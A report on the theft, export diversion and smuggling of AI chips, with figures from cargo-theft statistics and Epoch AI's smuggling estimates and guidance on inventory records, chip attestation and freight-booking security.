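# Securing and Tracking AI Chips: Preventing Theft and Accounting for Every Unit

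## What there is to steal, and why it is worth stealing

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor for training or running artificial-intelligence models. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), processors originally designed to draw images on screens. The American company Nvidia designs most of the GPUs in data centres. A chip fits in one hand and costs tens of thousands of dollars. Demand has exceeded supply for several years, and the United States restricts sales of the most capable chips to some countries, especially China. Thieves steal chips from trucks and warehouses, while smugglers buy them lawfully and pass them to customers barred by export law. Owners, insurers and governments all want to know where the chips are, which depends on record-keeping as much as on locks and guards.

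### Chips, servers and racks

A bare chip seldom travels far by itself. A server builder mounts several chips, commonly eight, in one computer along with ordinary processors, memory, network links and cooling. This computer, called a server, is what people most often ship, steal or inspect. Servers are held in tall cabinets called racks. In some recent Nvidia designs, a single rack contains 72 chips wired together to work as one machine.

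Nvidia publishes no list price for its data-centre chips, and large buyers negotiate their own, so the most reliable public figures come from criminal cases and press investigations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, collects several of these figures in its smuggling study *Diversion and resale* (2026). In the largest case, US prosecutors allege that a scheme diverted $2.5 billion of servers, which Epoch AI estimates held about 80,000 chips, or roughly $31,000 per chip. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 chips in hardware worth $4.6 billion, or about $34,000 per chip. In smaller cases involving older chips, the figure is closer to $25,000.

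The two larger figures are the price of whole servers divided by the number of chips inside, so they include each chip's share of the rest of the machine. At those rates, an eight-chip server costs $250,000 to $270,000, and a 72-chip rack costs about $2.3 million to $2.4 million. These prices come from deals made in 2025 or earlier. A server that leaves the factory in late 2026 probably costs a good deal more, because it has newer chips and more expensive memory.

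How much more is hard to say. ABC News' *$11.4M shipment of Nvidia cargo stolen in California heist* (2026) quotes Olaf Groth, a business professor at UC Berkeley, who put the price of a "chip" at about $550,000 in the United States and $1 million or more abroad. These prices make sense for a server but cannot be right for a single chip. The stolen load was six pallets worth $11.4 million, which at $550,000 each comes to about 21 units. Twenty-one servers on six pallets is a believable load, but 21 chips would be only three or four to a pallet, less than half of what goes into one server. Newer chips and scarce memory could explain a server price about twice that of the earlier deals. Since the $550,000 figure is one professor's round number, it is usable only as a rough late-2026 price for a high-end server.

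### From the factory to the second-hand market

Nvidia designs its chips and pays other companies to make them. Contract manufacturers, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, print the circuits onto silicon wafers, and packaging plants join each processor to stacks of fast memory. Companies such as Supermicro and Dell then assemble the servers and racks. The largest cloud companies buy directly from these server builders. Smaller customers go through a distributor, who buys in bulk, or a reseller, who supplies the final user. After using the hardware in a data centre for some years, the owner sells it to a broker or refurbisher, returns it to a leasing company or sends it for scrap.

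Other businesses, such as truckers hired by freight brokers, warehouse operators and repair shops, hold the chips between any two of these firms but never own them. Ownership and possession therefore change at different times, often on different paperwork. The chain of custody is the unbroken record of who held a chip, where and when. A seller may know exactly who owns a server but have only a trucking company's word for where it is.

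### Theft, diversion and plain loss

Theft means taking chips from their owner without consent. In December 2024, thieves took more than $7 million worth of Nvidia chips from a California warehouse within a day of their scheduled delivery to a Supermicro site in San Jose (Rogelberg 2026, *Organized crime is building an AI hardware cargo theft economy*).

In diversion, a buyer acquires chips and then passes them to a person, place or use that export law forbids. The original sale may be lawful. Epoch AI's list of cases includes one involving the company Hao Global, in which a plea deal indicates that 1,776 Nvidia H100 chips reached China.

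Chips can be lost without any crime. Suppose a technician swaps a faulty card for a spare and forgets to scan either one. At the next count, the ledger still lists the faulty card in the server when it is really in a repair bin in another building.

When somebody first notices a gap, nobody can tell which of these has happened, because the only evidence is a serial number in the records and an empty slot. The unaccounted difference is the number of chips the records show as present minus the number found. Megaspeed is the largest public example. According to the press investigation that Epoch AI cites, Nvidia catalogued servers and racks equivalent to some 86,000 chips across Megaspeed's sites, but Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000. Smugglers may have taken the missing 50,000 to China, but some may have been in storage, in transit or at a site outside the catalogue. Epoch AI's model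 allows for the possibility that none were diverted.

A company that keeps its theft log in the security office, its export files in the legal department and its asset ledger in accounts will struggle to explain a gap like that, because each office can assume that another has the explanation. Theft and diversion also overlap. A stolen server may end up with a smuggler who otherwise buys through front companies, and an insider who diverts chips has good reason to record them as stolen or scrapped. If every department writes to one record for each serial number, an investigator can at least rule out some explanations.

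### Why thieves and smugglers want them

The six pallets of Nvidia hardware in the ABC News story, which vanished on the way from Oakland to Texas in August 2026, were worth $1.9 million each. Cargo thefts in the United States and Canada, which usually take a trailer-load or part of one, averaged $273,990 in 2025, according to Verisk's *Cargo Theft Losses Surge to Estimated $725 Million in 2025* (2026). One pallet was worth about as much as seven average thefts, and the whole shipment as much as more than forty.

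Most other data-centre equipment is worth far less per pallet. TechSpot reports that the California Highway Patrol recovered eight pallets of server switches made for Meta, worth $550,000 in total, or under $69,000 a pallet.

Enterprise computing shipments worth several million dollars frequently move as conventional dry freight, with only the security used for ordinary goods, according to Verisk's *Cargo Theft Losses More Than Double to $304 Million in Q2* (2026). Ben Wilkens of the National Motor Freight Traffic Association, a trade body, told reporters that prosecution rates are low enough to make cargo theft "a very high-reward, low-risk crime".

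Scarcity is another motive for theft, and it extends beyond AI chips. Rogelberg describes a shortage of memory chips that technology experts fear will last for years, and Verisk expected thieves in 2026 to target memory modules and storage drives as well as enterprise computers. A thief who cannot sell a whole server can therefore still sell some of its parts. Memory modules are also harder to trace than GPUs because they are small and fit many machines.

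Thieves and smugglers can also find buyers in China, which has a robust grey market for the chips. Selling export-controlled chips is not illegal inside China, according to Epoch AI, and sellers advertise openly. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 domestic listings for controlled chips. Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged around 1,200 GPUs per server listing and 400 per card listing. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable, and sellers may advertise chips they don't have, so the listings are better evidence that sellers expect customers than that they hold this much stock.

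Export controls also create a gap between the maker's price and the resale price. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports of advanced chips in October 2022 and widened the rules a year later. Epoch AI puts resale prices at 1.5 to 2 times the maker's price, though individual cases vary. One dealer's chips went from about $50 million to $103 million, while another's went from $180 million to $230 million, a markup of only 28 percent. Groth's "about double" is therefore at the high end of a believable range.

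Traders told the Financial Times in June 2026 that the black-market price in China of Nvidia's RTX 6000 Pro, a workstation chip, had more than doubled since the start of the year, according to Rogelberg. The figure compares Chinese prices in January and June, so it should not be quoted as a ratio between Chinese and US prices. It does show that the reward for smuggling a given chip can change a great deal within six months.

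The premium matters more to a smuggler than to a thief. A smuggler who buys chips at full price profits only from the markup abroad, so looser export rules could ruin the business. A thief pays nothing for the chips and would still profit by selling them at half price in Los Angeles.

### How much thieves take

The most quoted theft statistics come from CargoNet, a reporting network that the insurance-data company Verisk runs for the United States and Canada. Press accounts of its 2025 figures contradict one another. Truckers News ran the headline *Number of cargo thefts up 18% in 2025*, while Rogelberg reports that incidents fell from 3,854 to 3,594.

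Verisk's own release shows that total supply-chain crime events, a category wider than completed thefts, were nearly flat, at 3,594 in 2025 against 3,607 in 2024. Confirmed cargo thefts within that total rose 18 percent, from 2,243 to 2,646. Rogelberg's 3,854 matches neither this release nor Verisk's *Cargo Theft Surges to Record Levels in 2024* (2025), which gave 3,625. It may be a later count of 2024 that includes more late reports. These keep arriving for months, so comparing a later count of one year with an early count of the next can create a false decline. Verisk avoids this by comparing both years at the same cut-off date in January.

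CargoNet estimated losses for 2025 at nearly $725 million, up 60 percent. (The Loadstar's *Your tracking system is now a weapon* misattributes the figure to Overhaul, a freight-monitoring company.) The total is almost exactly the 2,646 confirmed thefts multiplied by the average of $273,990. Many victims state no value, and Verisk's *Cargo Theft Surges 13% Year-Over-Year in Second Quarter 2025* (2025) mentions that CargoNet fills those gaps with averages. By 18 November 2025, CargoNet had recorded about $318 million at an average of $278,797, according to Verisk (2025), which implies about 1,140 loads with a known value. So probably about half of the annual total rests on the assumption that loads without a stated value are worth as much on average as the rest.

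The first-quarter 2026 figures below come from Verisk's *Incident Volume Falls as Organized Crime Reshapes Cargo Theft Landscape* (2026), and the second-quarter figures come from its August release. The third-quarter count is also from Verisk, while the loss figure for that quarter comes from Guthrie's *Fewer cargo thefts, bigger losses* (2026). The nine-month total comes from Claims Journal's *Verisk* (2026).

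| Period | Incidents | Estimated losses |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2026 | 767 | $131.6 million |
| April–June 2026 | 677 | $304.6 million |
| July–September 2026 | 547 | $230.1 million |
| January–September 2026, as of November | 2,072 | $718.9 million |

The quarterly figures as first published add up to 1,991 incidents and $666 million, less than the nine-month total, presumably because of late reports. Incidents fell 25 percent from the same months of 2025, while losses rose 39 percent, nearly matching the total for all of that year. A few very large thefts account for much of the rise in losses, and Verisk warns that they heavily influenced its second-quarter average of $564,009. The size of the drop in thefts is less certain. CargoNet's third-quarter count was down 33 percent from a year earlier, but Insurance Journal's *Despite Slight Drop in Q3, Cargo Theft Triples at Truck Stops*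 (2026) reports another count that was down only 8 percent.

AI hardware accounts for few incidents but figures more prominently in the largest losses. Computers and accessories made up 20 of the third quarter's 547 incidents, down from 24 a year earlier, while food and drink made up 94. Nineteen thefts reached $1 million or more, up from nine a year earlier, and Claims Journal says many of them involved high-value electronics and data-centre materials.

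Overhaul's separate tally of stolen AI equipment has passed $150 million since the company began tracking, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *Thieves stole an Nvidia-branded truck filled with just 20,000 pounds of sand*. AI-related thefts are up 34 percent since 2024, and the value taken is up more than 110 percent. Wilkins (2026), in *Thieves Are Making a Fortune Heisting AI Data Center Equipment*, cites experts who put the loss since June 2026 alone at over $100 million. If the two figures count the same things, much of the loss is very recent. Both figures cover data-centre equipment in general, not only chips, and Overhaul sells protection against this kind of theft. FreightWaves' *Cargo thieves are following the AI boom* describes AI infrastructure as still a small subset of cargo theft.

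All these tallies count only reported thefts, and victims may keep quiet for fear of alarming customers or insurers. The American Transportation Research Institute estimates that cargo theft costs the trucking industry as much as $6.6 billion a year, according to Heavy Duty Trucking, about twenty times the $332 million that CargoNet's reports showed for 2023. Gizmodo's *Communities Might Not Want Data Centers, but Thieves Do* cites a Department of Homeland Security figure of up to $35 billion. These estimates are too far apart to be measuring the same thing, and none of them isolates AI chips. CargoNet also covers only the United States and Canada, although chips pass through Taiwan, Malaysia and Singapore, and a freight network will rarely receive reports of cards that employees carry out of data centres.

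### How much smugglers move

Cargo statistics also leave out diversion, since the owner of a diverted chip has usually sold it willingly. The main estimate of diversion, from Epoch AI, is that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, with 90 percent confidence and a median of 660,000. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, measured in 8-bit operations per second, so newer chips such as Nvidia's B200 count for more than one. In physical chips, the median is about 466,000, with a range of 211,000 to 1.09 million.

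Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways. The first starts with the diversion of chips from lawful supply chains. Epoch AI built a database of allegations from indictments and investigative journalism, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It discounted this total for accusations that may be false or overstated and for chips that may never have arrived, then scaled it up for undetected smuggling. This last adjustment affects the result most. Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter of diversion is detected, with a plausible range of 10 to 80 percent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The resulting median is about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

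The second estimate starts from the market inside China. Following an earlier CNAS method, the researchers multiplied the number of vendors in 2024, between 38 and 150, by the number of chips each sells in a year, from about 200 to 12,000. They then added an amount for buyers who import chips without a dealer. The result is about 700,000 chips, with a long tail of higher possibilities.

The published figure blends the two estimates, with more weight on the diversion side because indictments give specific quantities. The two ranges overlap, which is mildly reassuring, but they are not fully independent because both draw on journalists' reports and some of the same cases. The CNAS estimate for 2024 alone was 140,000 chips, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. Trade records provide another check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes a September 2026 analysis showing that China recorded $3.8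 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. Two countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port, but a gap of $3.2 billion is what smuggling on this scale would produce.

As Rogelberg notes, Epoch AI did not attribute these chips to cargo theft. The large cases in its database begin with a purchase. Diversion appears to involve much more money than cargo theft. At $25,000 to $34,000 each, 466,000 chips are worth $12 billion to $16 billion, while CargoNet's estimates for all stolen freight over the same two years total about $1.2 billion.

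## Giving every chip an identity and a record

Neither an owner nor an outside inspector can work out how many chips are missing without a reliable list of the chips that should be there. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, point out that a visit can confirm the right chips are present only if someone has already recorded which ones those are. US export law mostly does not require such a record. The general record-keeping rule for exporters leaves out inventory logs, and the filings BIS holds add up shipments over time but do not show what is in a building today. BIS does require logs and twice-yearly reports from Data Center Validated End Users, which are data centres it has approved in advance to receive controlled chips.

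### Identifiers, from the carton to the key

A chip arrives with at least six identifiers, each of which identifies the carton, the server, the board or the chip itself. In the table, a module is the removable unit that carries a GPU. It may be a card that plugs into a slot or, in most eight-chip servers, a block fixed to a shared baseboard.

| Identifier | Who assigns it | How staff read it | Power needed? | How easily it can move or be copied |
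|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carton label | Shipper or server builder | By eye or scanner | No | Very easily, with any label printer |
| Chassis serial | Server builder | Label on the case, or management software | Only for the stored copy | The label moves easily, the stored copy less so |
| Printed module serial | Chip maker | Label and bar code on the module | No | Easily |
| Stored module serial | Chip maker | Driver or management software | Yes | Stays with the board, but altered software can report a false one |
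| GPU's unique ID (UUID) | Chip maker | Driver software | Yes | Stays with the GPU, but altered software can report a false one |
| Device key | Chip maker | Nobody reads it; software tests it with a challenge | Yes | Only by moving the chip or extracting the secret from it |

Nvidia (2023) tells customers to look for the printed serial number near the metal bracket at the rear of the card. In an assembled server, that usually means pulling the machine out and opening it. It is quicker to run nvidia-smi, a command-line program that lists the GPUs in a running machine and their stored serial numbers. According to Nvidia's manual for the program, the stored serial matches the printed one, so each can be used to check the other. If the two disagree, someone has either moved the sticker or scanned the wrong part.

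The manual calls this serial globally unique, but it is unique only to the board, and Nvidia warns that several GPUs on one board may share it. To identify a single GPU, Nvidia recommends the UUID or the bus ID. The bus ID describes the GPU's position in the machine and can change when a technician moves the card, so only the UUID suits a permanent record. But the UUID isn't printed on any label, so a storekeeper can't read it from a boxed spare. An inventory therefore needs both the serial and the UUID. It should never use the driver's simple numbering (GPU 0, GPU 1 and so on), because the order may change when the machine restarts.

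Many servers also contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer for remote administration, which can list parts even when the operating system is down. Some controllers cannot list GPU serials, however. Nvidia's 2023 guide prints two sample replies from a controller in which a baseboard and a GPU have the same serial and the chassis serial is blank. These are probably placeholder values, but a program that collected them would record two different parts under one serial number. Storing the type of part with each serial avoids this.

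### How a chip proves its identity

None of these numbers is secret. Anyone who has seen a serial can print it on a new sticker, and a computer with altered software can report whatever serial its operator chooses. Attestation is harder to fake because it relies on a secret that never leaves the chip.

The secret is a private key. The chip signs messages with it, and anyone can check the signatures with the matching public key. DMTF, an industry association that writes standards for managing computers, publishes the common rules for doing this between computer parts in its *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025). In March 2026, DMTF (2026) announced that the international standards bodies ISO and IEC had adopted an earlier version of SPDM as ISO/IEC 25706:2026.

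The maker installs the key pair during or after manufacture. SPDM leaves the method to the maker but strongly recommends a different, randomly generated key for every device, since nobody could tell apart two devices with the same key. The maker normally also issues a certificate, a signed statement that ties the public key to that device. A check on an Nvidia GPU then goes like this:

1. The verifier, a program run by the owner or by a service the owner trusts, generates a nonce. This is a random number that nobody else could have predicted and that will almost certainly never come up again.
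2. The chip combines the nonce with measurements of its firmware and signs the resulting report with its private key.
3. The verifier checks the signature with the chip's public key, and checks that the report contains the right nonce. A genuine report that someone recorded last month and played back today fails here.
4. The verifier follows the chain of certificates. An intermediate authority has signed the device's certificate, a higher authority has signed the intermediate's, and so on up to a root certificate that belongs to the maker and that the verifier already trusts.
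5. The verifier asks the maker whether it has revoked any certificate in the chain, for instance because a key leaked.
6. The verifier compares the firmware measurements with the maker's reference values. This step matters more for security than for inventory, but altered firmware is a good reason to look at a machine in person.

Nvidia's *TPM Certificates* describes such a chain for the security chips in its switch trays, the units that connect GPUs in a rack. Nvidia's root authority certifies an intermediate authority at headquarters, which certifies a separate authority for each manufacturing facility. The facility's authority then certifies individual devices. A criminal who got hold of one facility's signing key could create false identities that passed step 4, and Nvidia would have to revoke that facility's certificate, so the revocation check is necessary.

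The revocation check is also easy to get wrong. In Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, a reference list of the results its attestation software returns, the check has its own nonce, so that nobody can replay an old "good" answer about a certificate that Nvidia has since revoked. The sample command in Nvidia's *API Documentation* for the revocation service turns off both this nonce and the check on the reply's signature. That is fine for testing, but an owner who copied the command into an inventory system would lose much of the protection.

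Nvidia developed GPU attestation for confidential computing, a mode that protects data while the chip processes it, but its software can also collect attestation evidence from GPUs outside that mode. The procedure for a single GPU is the same for the Hopper and Blackwell generations, according to Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes how SPDM attestation also works on several of the company's switches and network adapters, so the method can cover other parts of a server besides its GPUs.

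### Where the proof stops

A successful check proves that a device with a particular Nvidia-certified key signed the challenge after the verifier issued it. If nobody has extracted the key, that device is one particular chip, and it was working when it signed.

A signed reply does not prove where the chip is. The challenge and reply travel over a network, so a chip in another building could answer just as well, though a verifier can estimate distance separately by timing the replies. The reply does not prove who owns the chip either, because a stolen chip signs exactly as it did before the theft. *GPU Claims* lists no result for location or ownership.

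In principle, an owner could add its own certificate to the chip. SPDM provides extra slots for certificates that the device's users define. An unfinished draft from the Open Compute Project, a group that shares data-centre hardware designs, describes how to issue an identity certificate to a device. The draft does not cover revocation, which is a serious gap because a seller would need a way to cancel its certificate after a sale. Nvidia's *eRoT (External Root of Trust)* also rules out attestation certificates from anyone but Nvidia on the separate security chips it covers. For now, proof of ownership comes from invoices and contracts, and the inventory has to connect them to the hardware.

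A chip may fail to respond to a check because it is missing, switched off or boxed, or because the verification service is down. Intel's Trust Authority, for example, a service that can check a server's processor and its GPU together, passes the GPU evidence to Nvidia and returns an error if Nvidia's service is unavailable. An inventory system should therefore record "no response" separately from "failed", and keep the date of the last successful check.

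An owner also has to tie the proof to the label. The current version of Nvidia's results identifies the device by a "universal entity ID" and omits the board serial and the UUID, though version 1.0 included the UUID. The owner should therefore read all of these identifiers in one session when the server first starts and store them together, so that a valid signature can later be traced to a specific sticker on a specific module. Nvidia's *Device Queries* lists software calls that return the serial, the UUID, the GPU's certificate and the attestation report.

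The owner should store the certificate that identifies the hardware, because its key pair stays the same for the life of the device. SPDM allows a chip to create further certificates below that one, and their keys may change whenever someone updates the firmware. If an inventory stored the lowest certificate in the chain, a routine update could make every chip in a data centre appear new.

### The fields of a usable record

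Each part that someone could remove and sell needs its own entry. For an eight-GPU server, that means at least ten: the chassis, the baseboard and eight modules. Memory modules and network cards deserve entries too, especially at current memory prices. Each entry should contain:

- the type of part, its model, printed serial and UUID, and a fingerprint (a short digest) of its hardware certificate
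- its parent, which is the part it sits in, and its position there
- its owner, the company with legal title
- its custodian, the company or person physically holding it
- its exact location, down to the rack unit or shelf
- its status, such as in transit, in service, spare, awaiting repair, sold, scrapped or missing
- the date and time of the last sighting, and the evidence for it

Software can work out a part's children from the parent fields, so nobody has to maintain a second list. It can also fill in some positions automatically. On supported systems, nvidia-smi reports a GPU's slot, tray and chassis serial number. This is especially useful for a 72-chip rack, where each chip sits in a tray inside the rack.

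Staff should take the most care with the evidence field. A signed reply from the chip is better evidence than a scanned label, which is better than an email from the supplier. The system should not update the "last seen" date when somebody edits an entry, because correcting a typing error would then make a missing chip look present. Staff should also add new events without erasing old ones, so that an investigator can see who changed what.

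In May 2025, the association DMTF published a common data format for field-replaceable units, the parts that technicians can swap (DMTF, 2025). Such a format should make it easier to combine records from several server builders.

The best-known official benchmark for an inventory like this is control CM-8 in Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CM-8 calls for an inventory that matches the real system, includes every component, counts none of them twice and has enough detail for tracking. Optional enhancements add updates whenever staff install or remove a component, automatic detection of unauthorised components, and the names or roles of the people accountable for each component.

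CM-8 lets the organisation decide how detailed its inventory should be and how often to review it. A company with one line per server could therefore satisfy the basic control and still not notice a missing GPU. Owners of AI chips should require in their policy that the inventory list each individual module.

### One server, before and after a repair

Suppose a fictional company, Northfield AI, keeps an eight-GPU server in a building run by Harbour Colocation. Northfield is the owner and Harbour the custodian of all ten parts. The server is in service in Hall 2, rack C14, and its entries on 2 September look like this:

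| Part | Printed serial | UUID ending | Parent and position | Last sighting | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chassis | CH-20417 | – | Rack C14, units 21–28 | 2 Sept, 09:10 | Label scan |
| Baseboard | BB-5531 | – | CH-20417 | 2 Sept, 09:40 | Management controller |
| Module | GM-7101 | 3f1a | BB-5531, position 1 | 2 Sept, 10:05 | Signed reply |
| Module | GM-7102 | 90c4 | BB-5531, position 2 | 2 Sept, 10:05 | Signed reply |
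| Module | GM-7103 | b72e | BB-5531, position 3 | 2 Sept, 10:05 | Signed reply |
| Module | GM-7104 | 11d8 | BB-5531, position 4 | 2 Sept, 10:05 | Signed reply |
| Module | GM-7105 | e605 | BB-5531, position 5 | 2 Sept, 10:05 | Signed reply |
| Module | GM-7106 | 4ab9 | BB-5531, position 6 | 2 Sept, 10:05 | Signed reply |
| Module | GM-7107 | c03d | BB-5531, position 7 | 2 Sept, 10:06 | Signed reply |
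| Module | GM-7108 | 58f7 | BB-5531, position 8 | 2 Sept, 10:06 | Signed reply |

On 19 November, the module in position 5 fails. A technician replaces it with a spare, GM-7260, and hands the failed module to a repair firm's courier. The other seven modules stay where they are, and these two entries change:

| Field | GM-7105 before | GM-7105 after | GM-7260 before | GM-7260 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
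| Parent | BB-5531, position 5 | None | None | BB-5531, position 5 |
| Owner | Northfield | Northfield | Northfield | Northfield |
| Custodian | Harbour | Repair firm | Harbour | Harbour |
| Location | Hall 2, rack C14 | In transit to repair depot | Spares cage, shelf 6 | Hall 2, rack C14 |
| Status | In service | Awaiting repair | Spare | In service |
| Last sighting | 18 Nov | 19 Nov | 2 Nov | 19 Nov |
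| Evidence | Signed reply | Label scan and courier's receipt | Label scan | Signed reply |

Northfield owned nine modules before the repair and nine after it. A ledger with one line for the server would look the same on both days, even if the failed module never reached the depot. The detailed record shows who last had that module and when.

The spare's UUID and certificate were already in its entry because staff had started it up in a test machine when it arrived. Without that step, Northfield would have known GM-7260 only by its sticker until the day of the repair. The UUID also lets software catch an unrecorded swap. If it finds a new UUID in position 5 and there is no matching repair job, someone should find out why.

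Nvidia's software also reports the total time that some GPUs have had a driver loaded. A supposedly new spare with thousands of hours on it is probably used. If a module's total has fallen since the last reading, staff may be looking at a different module with the same identifying number, though a fault in the stored data could also lower the total.

### Labels, tags and software

Staff can keep these entries up to date in several ways. The costs below are rough and exclude installation.

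| Method | Cost | What it covers | Main blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar code | Almost nothing per label, plus staff time for each scan | Any part with a visible label, with or without power | Labels inside closed servers; moved or copied labels |
| RFID tag | Cents for a simple tag, often dollars for one that works on metal, plus readers | Many tagged items at once, without a clear view of each | Metal that blocks the signal; tags separated from their parts |
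| Tamper-evident label | Cents to a few dollars, plus inspection time | Cartons, server lids and boxed spares | Damage that nobody checks for; skilled resealing |
| Software discovery | No tag, but work to install and maintain | Every GPU that is running and reachable | Anything switched off, boxed, broken or off the network |

The price of a label or tag hardly matters for a module worth around $31,000, but labour and downtime cost more. Scanning eight modules inside a working server may mean shutting it down, so most owners will want to scan individual modules on arrival and during repairs, and rely on software in between.

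An RFID tag contains a small radio chip that replies to a nearby reader. Passive tags are cheap and need no battery, but they work over a few metres at most. Battery-powered tags reach further and cost much more. RFID suits doorways and storerooms, where a reader can log a whole trolley of boxes as it passes. But the reader detects the tag, not the GPU, so a tag left on an empty box still registers as present. Printed labels have the same weakness. Avellar and Grunewald recount that prosecutors in the Super Micro smuggling case allege the defendants put serial-number stickers on non-working replicas.

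A tamper-evident label breaks or shows a mark when someone peels it off. It does not stop anyone from opening a box, and it works only if staff record its number when they apply it and check the number later. Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that governance hardware should also aim to make tampering visible, as nuclear inspectors do, because making it impossible is unrealistic. For a crate of spares, a numbered seal that staff check every week is probably more useful than an expensive one that nobody checks.

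Software can inventory thousands of running chips in minutes. The weaker method collects unsigned serial numbers and UUIDs from the driver. The stronger method adds attestation. For example, Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service runs a program on each machine that gathers signed evidence from the GPUs and sends it to Nvidia's verification service. Neither method detects a chip that is not running. Nvidia's command-line tool, nvidia-smi, returns different error codes when the driver is not loaded, the user lacks permission, or a GPU has become inaccessible. An inventory program should record these codes because a technician can fix the first two problems remotely, while the third may mean a broken chip or an empty slot.

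Bar codes and software together cover most needs, since bar codes work without power and software works without opening the machine. RFID is worth adding where many boxes pass through a few doors, and seals are worth adding wherever parts sit unattended.

Researchers have also proposed identifying chips by their physical imperfections. A physical unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit that turns tiny, random manufacturing differences into a repeatable fingerprint. In one common design, the chip reads the pattern of ones and zeros its memory cells fall into at power-up and corrects the few that vary between starts. The chip can use the result as a device key and regenerate it when needed, so there is no stored key to find when the power is off.

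Ansari rates hardware mechanisms on a four-step scale: currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, and speculative. PUFs would fall at different points on it depending on their use. Makers already sell small processors and programmable chips that use PUFs to protect keys, so that use is currently deployable. Using a PUF as the standard tracking identity for data-centre AI chips is further off, because the fingerprint has to stay stable through years of heat and ageing, and attackers have learned to predict the responses of some designs. It also would not close the largest gaps, since even a perfect fingerprint does not establish where a chip is or who owns it.

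### Common errors

The most common shortcut is to record only the chassis, because finance departments often buy and depreciate a server as one asset. A company with 1,000 eight-GPU servers would then have 1,000 entries and no separate record of its 8,000 GPUs. Someone could take one module from each of ten servers, about $310,000 worth of chips, and the records would not change. The finance system can keep one entry per server as long as it links to separate entries for the parts inside.

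Another error is to load the supplier's list of serials straight into the inventory without scanning the parts. The list describes what the supplier meant to send. If a module disappeared in transit or the packer picked the wrong one, the new owner's record starts out wrong, and nobody may notice until a count months later. By then the owner will struggle to show whether the loss happened at the factory, on the truck or in the building. Staff should load the list as "expected" and change each entry to "received" only after scanning the part. When the server first starts up, they can compare the supplier's serials with the printed labels and the serials read by the driver software. They should settle any mismatch before accepting the delivery, while the supplier and carrier are still responsible for it.

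Spares are the easiest parts to leave out of an inventory. Many inventory systems grew out of network monitoring, so they find only equipment that is switched on. CM-8, read strictly, may not cover spares either, because a boxed module does not yet belong to any system. If the company with 8,000 GPUs keeps 2 percent extra as spares, it has 160 modules on shelves, worth about $5 million. They are small, already out of the server and in working order. Failed modules waiting for repair also need to be recorded, since a thief can easily pass off a missing module as one that went back to the maker.

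## Protecting chips in trucks and warehouses

On 29 August 2026, a truck collected six pallets of Nvidia hardware in Oakland, California, for delivery to Fort Worth, Texas. ABC News reports that the pickup went as planned and that authorities identified the truck as belonging to a food transport company. Investigators later lost track of the truck in San Bernardino County, in Southern California. The victim reported the theft to Oakland police on 13 September, and police had announced no arrests by early November.

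The drive is about 1,700 miles, which takes a single driver three or four days, so the $11.4 million load was probably more than a week overdue by the time police heard about it. It is unclear from the public account whether the food company really sent the truck, thieves were using its name, or a genuine driver stole the load. Each explanation would mean that a different control was missing.

### Booking

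Many shippers hire a freight broker to find a carrier (a trucking company). Brokers often use load boards, websites where they list loads and carriers bid for them. Listings leave out the contents, but Fortune (2015) reported that thieves can still identify valuable loads from a high insurance minimum, a request for two drivers or a pickup address in a technology district. Posting strict security requirements on an open board can therefore reveal that a load is valuable.

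The simplest control is to keep AI chips off open boards. The owner instead books with a few carriers it already knows, under contracts that forbid them to pass the load to anyone else without written consent. This costs more per mile, and at busy times the owner may wait days for a truck. A compromise is to use a restricted exchange, such as the European one announced in June 2026, which admits only carriers with a valid security certificate from the Transported Asset Protection Association (TAPA), an industry body (Cargo Newswire, 2026).

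Careful booking can still fail if thieves control a broker's or carrier's computer. The FBI's *Cyber-Enabled Strategic Cargo Theft Surging* (2026), a public warning issued on 30 April, describes how criminals have done this since at least 2024:

1. They email a carrier or broker under a false name, typically with a link to a contract or to a complaint about poor service. The link installs remote-access software.
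2. They use the hijacked accounts to post fake loads, sometimes tens of thousands of them. Carriers who respond receive the same kind of link, which gives the thieves more accounts.
3. They bid on real loads in the name of a hijacked carrier, then hire another driver to collect the goods. That driver may know little or nothing about the scheme.
4. They alter the bill of lading, the document that lists the goods and their destination. The driver takes the load to a place where accomplices move it to another truck.

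The carrier whose name the thieves used may not find out until brokers call about missing loads. Sometimes the thieves also demand a ransom from the broker for the load's location.

A call about a shipment the company never arranged is an urgent warning sign. So is a new mailbox rule that forwards, hides or deletes an employee's messages, since it keeps the employee from seeing the thief's correspondence. The IT department should check for such rules in the accounts of everyone who books freight.

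### Checking the carrier

Interstate carriers in the United States register with the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which publishes their contact details. Brokers normally check that a carrier's registration is active and its insurance is adequate. These checks are no longer good evidence that a carrier is legitimate. The FBI warns that thieves change a hijacked carrier's contact details in its federal registration and update its insurance so that it can accept more valuable loads. A broker who then calls the listed number may reach the thief.

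The caller should instead use a number from an old contract or invoice and ask for someone who has handled earlier loads. The call takes perhaps ten minutes. The owner of a multimillion-dollar load won't have an old number for a new carrier, and can reasonably decide not to use that carrier until somebody has visited its depot.

A call-back works against impersonation but not against a criminal who has bought a real trucking company. The company's registration is genuine and may have years of clean history. Both escort attacks that WIRED reported in August 2026 involved motor carrier numbers that had recently changed hands, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cargo thieves ram security escorts to hijack AI hardware shipments in California*. FleetOwner's *Verisk CargoNet supports Manhattan district attorney indictment targeting multistate cargo theft ring* quotes a warning that criminal groups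 now spend more time building credible identities and choosing specific shipments.

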